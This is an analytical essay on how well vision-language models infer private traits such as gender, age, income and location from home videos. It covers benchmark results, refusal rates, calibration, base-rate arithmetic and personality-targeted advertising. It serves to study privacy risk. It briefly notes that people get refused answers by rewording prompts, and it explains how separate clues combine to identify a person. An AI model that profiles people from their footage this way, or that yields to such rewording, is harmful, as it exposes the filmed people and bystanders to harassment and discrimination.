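All the contributors were Chinese, and Zhang and colleagues adapted the questions to China, with income in yuan and location as a city, province and district. A model needs local knowledge to answer these. Qwen-VL-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got the location right in 27.7% of all clips when given full video, compared with 12.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More Chinese material in its training could explain this lead. But Alibaba's smaller Qwen-VL-Plus reached only 15.5%, and Claude did best on education. The models might rank quite differently on clips from Brazil or Poland.

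People volunteered for the study after seeing posters on social media, and received 5 yuan per clip for up to 20 clips. They could submit only videos they had already published, on platforms such as Bilibili, TikTok and YouTube, so the dataset leaves out videos that people keep on their phones and would not want strangers to see. The researchers then reduced 623 clips to 508 by removing static scenes, public events such as concerts, blurred footage and edited compilations. Real accounts also contain clips of these kinds, many of which probably reveal less.

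About 68% of the clips in the sample show a third-person view and only 23% a first-person view, and software detected people in nearly 80% of all clips. The results are therefore weaker evidence about smart glasses, which record what the wearer sees, than about ordinary social media clips.

The 508 clips also come from only 58 people, so they are not 508 independent tests of whether a model can recognise a person's gender. Qwen-VL-Max answered the gender question for about 378 clips. If its errors in different clips were unrelated, the margin of error on its 79% accuracy would be about four percentage points either way. If it were either right in all of a person's clips or wrong in all of them, the margin would be more than ten points. The true margin probably lies between these.

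The human judges were a narrow group too. Besides being young, they were mostly men (38 of the 60), and all but one had at least a bachelor's level of education. Older judges might have been better at guessing the age or income of someone in their fifties. But these judges were Chinese and watching Chinese clips, so they knew local customs and places that judges from elsewhere would not. If the clips had the same gender split as the original volunteers, answering "female" every time would have been right about 62% of the time, only five points below the judges' 67% accuracy on gender.

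### Do different models give the same answers?

The five models that received full video differed greatly in accuracy, and their order depends on how abstentions count:

| Model | Gender, answered clips (%) | Gender, all clips (%) | Age, answered clips (%) | Age, all clips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.3 | 38.4 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 79.0 | 58.8 | 49.9 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
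| Qwen-VL-Plus | 74.5 | 60.9 | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0 | 50.4 | 22.7 | 20.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B ranks first on gender when only the clips it answered are counted and last when all clips are counted, although its abstention rates are among the doubtful figures in the paper. No single number in this table represents what VLMs in general can infer.

How the video was supplied made a bigger difference than most changes of model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received sampled frames instead of the full video, its accuracy on age rose from 22.7% to 72.8% of answered clips. It abstained more often with frames, but the share of all clips it got right still more than doubled, to 48%. The full video contains everything in the frames, so the low score with full video may reflect a problem with how the model received or processed it more than a lack of clues.

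Two models with equal accuracy can still disagree about individual people, and their accuracy does not show how often. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) measured agreement directly in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, though on a simpler question. They gave three small open models 8,000 photographs and asked whether each of 67 private attributes was present. For gender, the question was whether a photograph showed a person whose gender was recognisable, not which gender it was.

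Agreement was highest for age group (Fleiss' kappa 0.69), followed by gender (0.68), hair colour (0.65), the presence of spectators (0.64) and a partly visible face (0.58). The other 62 attributes scored lower. Most of the top five can be seen directly in a picture. Models would probably agree less about income or political leaning, which they would have to infer.

The researchers also inspected photographs in which all three models found an attribute but the original human annotator had not, 50 for each of the five attributes. For age group, the models were right in 64% of these photographs because the annotator had overlooked it, but for gender they were right in only 18%. Typical mistakes involved statues, dolls and drawings of people. These percentages apply only to the disputed photographs. For gender, 382 of the 5,810 photographs on which the models agreed were disputed, which suggests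 that the models shared this kind of mistake in about 5% of the 5,810.

Agreement between models is useful but limited evidence, because models trained on similar images and text may make the same mistake about a statue or a tidy kitchen. An independent fact about the person is much stronger evidence than a second model's answer.

### Refusals and new versions

A model may also fail to answer because its developer trained it to refuse. *MultiPriv* shows how much such refusals can affect a measurement of privacy risk. Its tests use 1,119 images and 40 invented people, and mainly measure whether a model can connect facts about the same person, so the scores do not measure accuracy on everyday video.

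| Model | Score over all questions | Score when it answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.87 | 0.88 | about 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.92 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 45% |

In the first column, GPT-5 scores about half as high as Qwen3-VL-32B and lower than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but in the second all three score about the same. GPT-5's low overall score comes mostly from refusals. It answered 55% of the questions and scored 0.91 on those. Multiplying the two gives 0.50, slightly above the reported 0.46, perhaps because the scores are averages over different tasks. The questions it answered may also have been easier than those it refused, so 0.91 could overstate its skill on the whole set.

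The overall score describes what someone gets by asking plainly. The score on answered questions is closer to what they might get after finding wording the model accepts, as Tömekçe and colleagues did with GPT-4V. In *MultiPriv*, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 0.52 to 0.57 in one comparison and Qwen3-VL's from 0.86 to 0.93. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.85 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same in both languages.

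"Unknown" answers in the video benchmark may hide some refusals of this kind. Given single frames, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "unknown" about gender 86% of the time, even though most of the clips contain people. Missing evidence may explain some of these answers, since some frames show nobody and the person on screen may not always be the one who made the video. But the rate is high enough to suggest that the model may also have declined to label people's gender. If so, Zhang and colleagues are only partly right to interpret abstention as a sign that many clips lacked sufficient evidence.

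Developers can change how readily a model refuses, so measured risk can fall between versions without any loss of skill, as the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggest. It can rise just as easily if a later version refuses less. Developers can replace a model that runs on their own servers with a stricter version for everyone, but anyone who has downloaded an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B can keep using that copy even if later versions are stricter.

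## What does video reveal that likes and text did not?

When Marta films her kitchen, she decides where to point the phone, but the video also records the furniture, the rota on the fridge, anyone who walks past the door and how steadily she holds the phone. She may not notice much of this even if she watches the clip before posting it. Likes can also reveal more than people intend, as the link between liking "Curly Fries" and intelligence shows. Marta chose each Like, though, and can delete any she regrets, but she would struggle to list everything in the video.

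### Rooms, possessions and filming style

Psychologists studied what rooms reveal about people long before VLMs existed. For *A room with a cue* (2002), Gosling and colleagues had observers rate people's personalities only from their offices or bedrooms. They compared these ratings with those given by the occupants and their peers, and with the rooms' physical features. Different observers formed similar impressions from the same room, and those impressions were somewhat accurate. Agreement and accuracy were generally higher than in research on first impressions of strangers.

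The study distinguishes the clues that observers use from valid clues, which are those that correlate with the trait. Neatness is a valid clue to conscientiousness if conscientious people keep neater rooms. The observers relied on valid clues, but stereotypes about sex and race also explained part of their agreement and accuracy. An observer who thinks a bedroom belongs to a woman may rate the occupant as more agreeable for that reason alone. Because women score slightly higher on agreeableness on average, this can make the ratings a little more accurate without revealing anything about the particular woman. A VLM could gain accuracy in the same way.

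These results are a good reason to think that even a silent clip with nobody in it could contain some information about personality. They also weaken the contrast between Likes, which build up over years, and a one-minute video, because Marta's bookshelf took years to fill too. But her clip shows only the part of the room she pointed the phone at, and some of the things it shows may belong to other people. The study also used human observers, so it shows that the clues exist but not that a VLM can use them.

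A video adds clues that a room alone lacks, such as how someone moves the camera. In the clip of stone railings described earlier, the model put the filmmaker's age at 18 to 25 partly because of the smooth handheld panning. It also inferred that she was single because no companion or relative appeared. That is weak evidence, since married people often film half a minute of scenery without their spouse in it.

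One of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote contains a similarly weak inference. In its worked example, the picture shows a street scene with a cartoon sculpture that has a red scarf and a red envelope, and the example answer is that a woman took it. In the version with step-by-step reasoning, the reason given is that playful subjects are more typical of female content creators. The researchers meant the example to show the model how to reason and lay out an answer, but it also encourages the model to rely on stereotypes.

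### How much does it help to see a person?

Zhang and colleagues sorted the clips in their benchmark into five groups by how much of the running time showed a person. Average accuracy rose from 12% in the group with the least to 39% in the group with the most. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points for occupation and 24 for gender.

The 12% is suspiciously low, because random guessing would average about 19% across the seven attributes even if it never got a location right. In these figures, "unknown" probably counts as a wrong answer. If so, part of the rise comes from the model answering more often when somebody is visible, not from better answers. The same paper reports averages of 44% for close-ups and 37% for long shots, which are too high to come from the same calculation.

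Clips full of people also differ from clips without them in other ways, including what their makers want viewers to look at, such as the maker's clothes in a fashion video or perhaps a mountain in a travel video. A better test is to hide the people in a clip and see whether the model's answers get worse.

### What happened when researchers hid objects

Zhang and colleagues did this with software that finds objects in a picture. It obscured every person in a clip, and the researchers then asked the model about the clip again. They repeated the test for other common objects, one type at a time. They also asked the model how much each object had contributed to its answers. These are the significant effects they describe:

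| What they hid | Attribute | Contribution according to the model (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Occupation | 97 to 100 | −7.2 |
| People | Age | 97 to 100 | −5.9 |
| People | Gender | 97 to 100 | −5.0 |
| Televisions | Income | 98 | −5.0 |
| Mobile phones | Location | 93 | +8.6 |

Hiding people lowered accuracy on gender by five points, far less than the 24-point gap between clips with many and few people in view. Most of that gap therefore probably comes from other differences between the clips and from how often the model answered. But the test may understate how much seeing people helps, because a blurred outline can still show that someone is wearing a dress.

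Hiding people had no significant effect on how well the model predicted education, marital status, income or location. This result is too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that, for these attributes, the model disregards people's appearance and relies almost entirely on the surroundings. The effect may have been too small for the test to detect, and the model's income predictions were already close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. Other clues, such as a rota in the frame, may also have made up for the missing person.

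The model named phones as important evidence of location, yet predicted location better when they were hidden. In the terms of the study of rooms, a phone would be an invalid clue that the model used anyway. But the software found phones in only 63 clips, so the 8.6-point gain amounts to about five clips at most. The researchers also report 70 comparisons, covering ten objects and seven attributes. If hiding objects had no effect, three or four of these would still pass the usual 5% threshold for significance by chance. The television result passed only that threshold, while the phone result passed at 1%. The result for people and occupation passed at 0.1%, so it is the most secure of the three.

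The researchers also asked the model which objects had contributed, but it could choose only from a fixed list of everyday things such as chairs, cups and phones. If it had recognised a city from its skyline, it could not give that as the reason and had to name something else. This may be why its explanations were least reliable for location. The correlation between an object's stated contribution and the effect of hiding it was 0.17 for location and 0.71 for gender.

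The human judges in the same study mentioned people in 72% of their explanations, compared with 5% for televisions and 4% for potted plants. In interviews, they also described searching for banners, adverts, road signs and famous landmarks. So a person trying to work out where Marta lives would look at the view through her window, and a good model probably would too, even if its explanation mentions her phone.

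### The person behind the camera

With a wearable camera, the wearer's face is out of view, which might seem to protect them. The benchmark by Li and colleagues tests this with seven tasks. Three of them are gender, race and age group, covered earlier. In the other four, a program receives a first-person clip and has to find a matching clip in a large collection. The table shows how often its first choice was right, in per cent:

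| What the program had to find | Random choice | Best result without training | Best result with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another first-person clip by the same wearer | 0.6 | 4.9 | 81.3 |
| The wearer, filmed by an ordinary camera | 0.6 | 7.3 | 50.3 |
| A clip from the same place | not reported | 28.6 | 89.2 |
| The same moment, filmed by another camera | 0.1 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

Without training for the task, the best model tested by Li and colleagues found the same wearer less than 8% of the time and the same place less than 30% of the time. The paper's summary wrongly says that models can recover identity and place with 70% to 80% accuracy without such training, but those figures come from models trained on matching pairs of clips. The researchers did not test conversational VLMs on these four tasks, so a current one might do better than the untrained models in the table.

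The trained models worked fairly well on new footage. In the collection filmed in people's homes, the best model found another clip by the same wearer 72% of the time, though it may have recognised the home rather than the person. This makes no difference to someone trying to link two anonymous clips of Marta's kitchen, but it would matter if she filmed the second clip at a friend's house.

Li and colleagues also examined which parts of the picture a VLM relied on to predict traits such as gender, and found that it focused particularly on the wearer's hands. This is plausible because hands can show skin colour, wrinkles and nail varnish. But a separate program that looked only at hands identified gender correctly in 45% of clips, which is worse than chance. It scored 65% for age group, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored 79%. Either the VLM extracts much more information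 from hands than that program did, or the hands matter less than they seem to.

### People who never chose to post

*Ego-Surfing* (2016) points out that first-person video includes anyone who comes into view, with or without their consent. The Likes studies covered only people who had opened an account and clicked on things. A neighbour who walks through Marta's kitchen may have no account and may not know the video exists, and he can't delete it.

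In some respects, a model can profile a bystander more easily than the person filming, because the bystander is on camera. In the wearable-camera benchmark, VLMs recognised the wearer's gender much better when another camera filmed the wearer. But a bystander is harder to profile in other respects, since he may be visible for only two seconds and the room isn't his. A model that treats the books on Marta's shelf as his will be misled.

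Neither video benchmark measured how accurately models profile bystanders. Zhang and colleagues asked only about the person who published the clip, and Li and colleagues asked only about the person wearing the camera. Results from ordinary cameras are a reasonable guide for visible attributes such as gender and age group, but they don't show how well a model could guess a bystander's job or income.

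*Ego-Surfing* proposes a search tool that would let people find themselves in large collections of first-person video. It searches using the movements of a person's own wearable camera, so it wouldn't help the neighbour unless he wore one too. A tool that searched for his face would help him, but a stranger could also use it to find him.

### From separate clues to a name

Several harmless details can identify someone when combined. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, cite a well-known finding that postal code, date of birth and gender together are unique for 87% of people in the United States. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Suppose that 8,000 people share a postal code. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give

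80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations

so most residents are the only one with their combination.

The attributes in the 508-clip benchmark are much coarser. Six age bands and two genders make 12 combinations, which leaves about 670 of the 8,000 people in each if they are evenly spread. Adding the 22 occupations reduces this to about 30. But the guesses also have to be right. With Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy on the clips it answered, and assuming unrelated errors, the chance of getting gender, age band and occupation all right is

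0.79 × 0.50 × 0.35 ≈ 0.14

In most cases, combining the three guesses would produce a small group that doesn't include the person. The errors are probably correlated, since a clip with one clear clue often has others, and for such clips the group would be more likely to include the person.

Exact clues are far more useful. If Marta posts a video of her cake on her birthday, with candles shaped like a 34, anyone can work out her date of birth. Similarly, one of the human judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues described how a viewer who had located the judge's university could then look up student records.

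Location narrows the search most, and VLMs can often infer it from a picture. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that they can do so even after someone has removed a photo's GPS data. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) cites several studies in which VLMs inferred location from subtle visual clues. However, people don't always film where they live. The 508-clip benchmark asked for the creator's place of residence, so a model that correctly recognised a beach in a holiday video could still get the answer wrong. A view from a kitchen window is better evidence of where someone lives, because the kitchen is usually their own.

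The next step is to link clues from different pictures to the same person. *MultiPriv* gives the example of going from a face to a name, then to an address, then to a car's number plate. Each invented person in the benchmark has ten images and a written description, which the models have to connect. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the best models, completed on average 88% of such chains in English and 73% in Chinese. It correctly connected a picture with a text about the same person about 95% of the time.

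A version of the same model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of 32 billion scored almost the same overall for linking, 0.871 compared with 0.874. A model that small can run on an ordinary laptop, so linking does not require access to a large company's servers. The task was easier than it would be with real footage, though, because the researchers had connected the items through explicit identifiers such as faces, names and fingerprints. *MultiPriv* acknowledges that real evidence may be noisier and less complete. Marta's kitchen video, for example, does not show her face, and it contains her name only if the rota shows it.

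*MultiPriv* concludes that reasoning matters more than perception, partly because many models scored much higher on linking than on recognising private details. But these scores come from different tasks, some of which required a model to mark the exact position of a detail in a picture. A model can fail at that and still read a name, so the comparison doesn't show which ability matters more.

Clips posted from one account are already linked. A model's ability to link clips matters more if Marta posts under her own name on one site and anonymously on another. If the model recognised the same kitchen tiles in clips from both sites, it could attach her name to the clips she thought were anonymous.

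VLMs may not reliably warn people about such combinations before they post. Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested eight VLMs on 6,736 images and found that the leading models recognised obvious risks but systematically underestimated those that arise from combining details. The study's risk scale also underrates some dangerous combinations. It sorts details into four levels, and a single detail from a higher level always outweighs any number from a lower one. A full name therefore counts as a greater risk than a postal code, date of birth and gender together, even if thousands of people have that name. If anything, this makes the models' underestimates more worrying, because they were low even by a scale that is itself too low for some combinations.

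### Nobody has to collect the answers first

*Who Can See Through You?* mentions work from before the Likes studies that inferred hidden attributes from social networks, and gender from film ratings. But few people could collect the labelled data that the Likes studies needed. With a VLM, a landlord or a former partner can ask about someone's private traits with a video clip and a one-sentence prompt.

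The wearable-camera results suggest that a labelled training set may add little for simple attributes. On gender, the best model trained on labelled footage scored 71.8% on the first collection, slightly below the best model without that training, and it was about 17 points behind in people's homes. Training helped with race by about seven points on the first collection, but not in the homes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the untrained models included much larger ones, but it does show that someone with a general model and no labelled data can match or beat researchers who trained smaller models for the task.

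Training on labelled data still clearly helped to find the same wearer in other first-person footage, where the best score was 81% with training and 5% without. Labelled data also let Kosinski and colleagues measure how often their predictions were wrong. A landlord who asks a VLM about a tenant's politics will get an answer or an "unknown", but no measure of how often such answers are wrong.

### What a clip leaves out

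Video lacks some of the information in Likes. Marta's Likes include a charity she supports and bands she has followed for years, but a short clip of her kitchen may show no sign of either. If it doesn't, a model can't recover those interests by analyzing the clip more closely.

Sound could fill some of these gaps. If Marta mentions her shift on the ward while she cooks, a model that processes the audio could pick this up without seeing the rota. Her voice may also carry information beyond her words. *HearSay Benchmark* cites several studies that trained specialised models to identify sensitive attributes from speech. As with Likes, these studies show that a model trained for the task can extract the information, but not that a general model can.

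According to *HearSay Benchmark*, earlier tests of general audio models relied on synthetic speech or clips from television series. An actor's voice is a poor substitute for the voice of someone talking at home, so the benchmark uses real recordings. It tests the voice on its own, whereas a video with sound combines the voice with words and pictures. Zhang and colleagues left sound out, so their results don't show how much it would add. Including sound would also expose more bystanders, because a microphone picks up people in the next room who are off camera.

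## How much can be concluded about one person?

A landlord who asks a VLM about Marta wants an answer about her, but the studies report how well a method works across hundreds or thousands of people. To apply a published correlation or AUC to Marta, we have to convert it into the chance that a particular answer is right.

### Which half of the population?

The least a personality prediction can do is place someone in the more or the less extraverted half of the population. If predicted and actual scores together follow a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of choosing the correct half is

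½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, picture the two scores as arrows at an angle whose cosine is r. The share of people whom the prediction puts in the wrong half equals that angle divided by 180 degrees. A correlation of 0 gives a right angle, so half of the predictions are wrong. A correlation of 0.30 gives about 73 degrees, so 40% are wrong.

| Correlation | Example | Correct half (%) |
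|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Interview models against questionnaires (Hickman and colleagues) | 53 |
| 0.30 | Computer predictions, pooled (*Digital data and personality*) | 60 |
| 0.38 | Facebook posts, average of five traits (Park and colleagues) | 62 |
| 0.43 | Openness from Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | 64 |

Predictions would need a correlation of 0.95 to be right nine times out of ten. Even when people take the same questionnaire twice, their two scores rarely correlate that strongly.

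These percentages are averages over everybody, and extreme predictions are more likely to be right. With r = 0.38, someone whose predicted extraversion is higher than that of 98% of people has about a 79% chance of being in the more extraverted half. For someone whose prediction is just above the middle, the chance is barely over 50%, and far more people are near the middle than at the extremes.

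A prediction of the actual score is even less informative. Suppose a questionnaire has an average score of 50 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. Without a prediction, there is a 95% chance that Marta's score lies between about 30 and 70. If a model with r = 0.38 rates her as more extraverted than 84% of people, the best estimate of her score rises to 54. The 95% range is still 36 to 72, which is only about three points narrower than before.

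### Rare attributes

When few people have an attribute, most positive predictions can be wrong even if the AUC is high. The Likes model distinguished gay from heterosexual men with an AUC of 0.88, but only 4.3% of the men were labeled "homosexual".

If the model's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, an AUC of 0.88 puts the two averages 1.66 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of heterosexual men is then 1.28 standard deviations above their average and 0.38 below the average for gay men, so the model flags about 65% of gay men.

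In a group of 10,000 men, 430 are gay and the model flags 279 of them. It also flags 957 of the 9,570 others. Only 279 of the 1,236 flagged men are gay, or about 23%. With the same model and the same cut-off, that share depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people in the population who have the attribute:

| Base rate (%) | Rightly flagged, per 10,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 10,000 | Flagged people who have the attribute (%) |
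|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 990 | 6 |
| 4.3 | 279 | 957 | 23 |
| 10 | 648 | 900 | 42 |
| 20 | 1,296 | 800 | 62 |
| 50 | 3,240 | 500 | 87 |

For women, the AUC was 0.75 and the base rate was 2.4%, so only about 8% of the women flagged in this way would be gay.

A stricter cut-off makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the model misses more people. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of heterosexual men, about half of the flagged men would be gay, but it would miss three quarters of the gay men. This result depends more on the assumed bell curves, because it uses only their tails.

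The labels came from the "Interested in" field of users' profiles, so a man who hid his orientation there would count as wrongly flagged even if the model was right. Although 23% is far from proof that a flagged man is gay, it is about five times the base rate, so a list of flagged men would be useful to someone looking for gay men to harass.

The same calculation applies to health. In the study of emergency patients, posts predicted a recorded diagnosis of depression with an AUC of 0.69, and one patient in six had the diagnosis. If a model flagged 10% of the patients without the diagnosis, about 36% of all the patients it flagged would have it. In a population where only 5% had the diagnosis, the figure would be about 13%.

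### Why the same errors matter less to an advertiser

Errors that make individual answers unreliable can be harmless in a statistic. In the example with 10,000 men, the model flags 12.4% of them. A researcher who knows that it flags 65% of gay men and 10% of others can work backwards:

(0.124 − 0.10) / (0.65 − 0.10) ≈ 0.04

This recovers the base rate almost exactly, even though most of the flags are wrong. It works only if the two error rates are the same in the new group as in the group where the researcher measured them.

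Predictions that are often wrong about individuals may still be useful to advertisers. If an advertiser splits an audience in half using predictions of extraversion with r = 0.30, about four people in ten end up in the wrong half. But the half predicted to be more extraverted is still, on average, about half a standard deviation more extraverted than the other. That difference may be enough for an advert to sell better in one half.

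*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Facebook campaigns. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers chose pages whose fans had scored especially high or low on a trait in the myPersonality data. They used "Making People Laugh" for extraversion, for example, and "Stargate" for introversion. They relied on a single Like per person, so their information about any individual was very weak.

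In the first campaign, women with such Likes saw adverts for a beauty retailer, some written for extraverts and some for introverts:

| Advert | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched their presumed personality | 1,576,505 | 238 | 15.1 |
| Did not match | 1,553,488 | 152 | 9.8 |

Matching raised purchases by about 54% and had no effect on clicks. Each half of the campaign cost roughly £1,900, so the cost per purchase fell from about £13 to £8. But matching produced only one extra purchase for every 19,000 women, so the retailer could profit from it without being able to say anything reliable about any individual woman.

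The other two campaigns gave weaker evidence. For a crossword app, matching adverts to openness raised installations by about 31% overall, but the benefit came from people low in openness, as those high in openness installed the app about equally often with either advert. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an introverted audience and compared the company's usual text with a calmer one ("Phew! Hard day?"). The calmer text did better, but the campaign had no extraverted audience, so the calmer text may simply have been a better advert. Further analyses by Matz and colleagues suggest that this was not the whole explanation.

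A more general objection is that a platform can show two adverts to different kinds of people even when the advertiser meant to compare them on similar audiences. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes research on this "divergent delivery". Because of it, such tests do not support causal conclusions the way randomised experiments do. In the beauty campaign, each text ran as both a match and a mismatch, so a generally better text cannot explain the result. But if Facebook showed each advert to different kinds of introverts, this could explain part of the difference.

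In three later experiments with 618 people, reported in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao found that when a language model tailored messages to the reader's personality, the effect depended on the product or action promoted. MIT Sloan reports that the benefit of targeting political adverts varied substantially between two policies, and may be smaller outside the experiment. Where targeting works, telling people about it may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested pop-up warnings on political adverts matched to people's openness, and the adverts kept their persuasive advantage.

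The same reasoning would apply to predictions from video if they were right slightly more often than chance. An advertiser loses about a tenth of a penny by showing the wrong advert. When an employer rejects an applicant because of a wrong prediction, the applicant suffers most of the harm. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* concludes that predictions from Facebook data are not accurate enough for assessing people.

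### Are confident answers more often right?

Low average accuracy would matter less if a model could pick out the answers it was likely to get right. In the 508-clip benchmark, the average confidence that Zhang and colleagues report for Qwen-VL-Max bears little relation to its accuracy on the clips it answered:

| Attribute | Average stated confidence (%) | Right, answered clips (%) |
|---|---|---|
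| Gender | 62 | 79 |
| Occupation | 61 | 35 |
| Marital status | 46 | 67 |
| Income | 45 | 18 |

The model's average confidence was about the same for gender and occupation, but it was right more than twice as often on gender. The comparison is approximate because the averages may include clips for which the model answered "unknown".

Confidence could still help if, within a single attribute, it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with sampled frames, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.63 for gender and 0.54 for marital status. With the full video, the same model's correlation for gender was −0.04. For Qwen-VL-Max, the correlation was 0.31 for gender and 0.28 for occupation. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it was −0.35 for occupation, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

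If a model gave half its answers with high confidence and half with low confidence, a correlation of 0.31 between confidence and correctness, as for Qwen-VL-Max on gender, would mean that it was right in about 92% of its high-confidence answers and 66% of the others, which would be a useful difference. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on occupation, the figures would be about 29% and 64%, so a landlord who relied only on high-confidence answers would be wrong more often than one who relied only on low-confidence answers.

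The correlation of 0.63 may also be inflated. Zhang and colleagues excluded "unknown" answers from some analyses, but it is unclear whether they did so here. When given sampled frames, Gemini abstained on gender for 43% of clips. If these abstentions were counted as wrong answers with low confidence, part of the correlation would come from clips on which Gemini made no guess.

People were no better at judging whether their own answers were correct. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was highest for occupation, at 0.09, and was 0.03 for gender.

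Developers can train models to give better-calibrated confidence. In a well-calibrated model, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But a model that assigned 79% confidence to its prediction for every clip, and was right on 79% of them, would be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would not help anyone decide which predictions to trust.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found signs of a similar problem in small open VLMs. They tested whether stated confidence depended on the preceding reasoning in a model with 4 billion parameters and in a version of it trained for better calibration. When they replaced the model's description of an image with a different one, stated confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons for the original model and 82% to 90% for the version with calibration training.

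They then hid growing portions of the model's reasoning from it. Its confidence fell a little as they hid more, but rose again when they hid everything. Finally, they looked at places where the model had written something like "wait" or "let me recheck", and found no systematic drop in confidence afterwards. In one case the original model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

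Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can appear well calibrated by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without assessing its answer to the current question. A model analyzing video might state high confidence about gender because gender is usually easy to predict, even when the clip shows only a river. They also cite research by Du and colleagues in which VLMs' confidence barely changed when the image was degraded. These experiments used small models and mostly mathematical questions, so they don't establish how a leading model of late 2026 would behave on home video. But they show that good calibration on average is insufficient evidence that a particular confidence figure is reliable.

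### A number or a paragraph

A model fitted to Likes might return a score of 0.62 for Marta's extraversion, which looks uncertain. A VLM might instead write that the person in the kitchen is probably a nurse because there is a rota on the fridge and comfortable shoes by the door.

The paragraph is more persuasive partly because some of it is true. The landlord can see the rota and the shoes in the clip, which confirms that the model described the kitchen correctly, but the inference from those objects to Marta's job is still doubtful. The rota might belong to a flatmate. Because the shoes and the rota both fit the conclusion, they can seem like two independent pieces of evidence, but a model that had already predicted "nurse" could find details to fit that prediction in almost any kitchen.

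In the benchmark's example of the man filming air conditioning, the model also estimated his monthly income at 8,000 to 12,000 yuan, reasoning that he was in an expensive shopping mall but did not appear to buy any luxuries. The estimate may have been right, but Qwen-VL-Max did hardly better than guessing on income, and a reader could not tell this from such a sensible-sounding explanation.

The model generated the percentages for each object's contribution in the same way as the rest of its text. They are not measurements, and they were often a poor guide to what mattered.

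It is less certain whether such explanations change what people do. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which changing an AI system's explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction, but not their tendency to follow its recommendations. A written justification may also help a careful reader. If the model mentions a hospital rota but the paper on the fridge is a school timetable, Marta's landlord can spot the mistake, which would be impossible from the number 0.62 alone.

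### Harm from wrong answers

When a correct inference causes harm, it usually does so by revealing a fact that the person wanted to keep private. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what VLMs might infer from their videos. Eight worried about strangers identifying them. One feared that men who discovered she was in the same city would harass her with private messages. Another had been "dumbfounded" when a model named the street in a photograph of a pigeon.

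Some interviewees also feared mistakes. One imagined posting a video filmed near Batu Caves, a Hindu temple site in Malaysia, and a model inferring that the interviewee was a local Indian interested in Buddhism. The false profile might then affect what a platform recommended or change how other people saw the interviewee. The same interviewee also saw an advantage in errors, because a model that misidentified a landmark would not reveal the real location.

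The interviewees disagreed about how much errors matter. Some thought a model would remember a mistake and keep using it, so they felt they had to correct the model. Others ignored wrong inferences because they revealed nothing true. Both reactions depend on the person seeing the inference. Marta could correct a chatbot that called her an engineer, but she couldn't correct a landlord who never told her that a model had put her in the lowest income band.

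The interviews covered 17 people, most of them students, so they can identify kinds of harm but not how common those harms are. The participants also mostly described what they feared rather than what had happened to them. In their paper on the 508 clips, Zhang and colleagues add that a wrong inference could exclude someone from adverts for well-paid jobs or from financial products, and that a correct inference can cause similar harm if a platform shows people only what fits their profile.

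For some attributes, a false answer can be as dangerous as a true one. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life "even if incorrect". Their example was a shop that predicts pregnancy from purchases and sends vouchers for maternity clothes to an unmarried woman, whose family may react violently whether or not she is pregnant. In the calculation with 10,000 men, anyone who attacked the men on the list would attack 957 heterosexual men and 279 gay men, so the low accuracy would protect neither group.

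The interview researchers recommend that a VLM express uncertainty or ask the user for clarification when its confidence is low. This helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B had followed this advice when predicting occupation, it would have hedged on many of its correct answers and stated many of its mistakes as facts.
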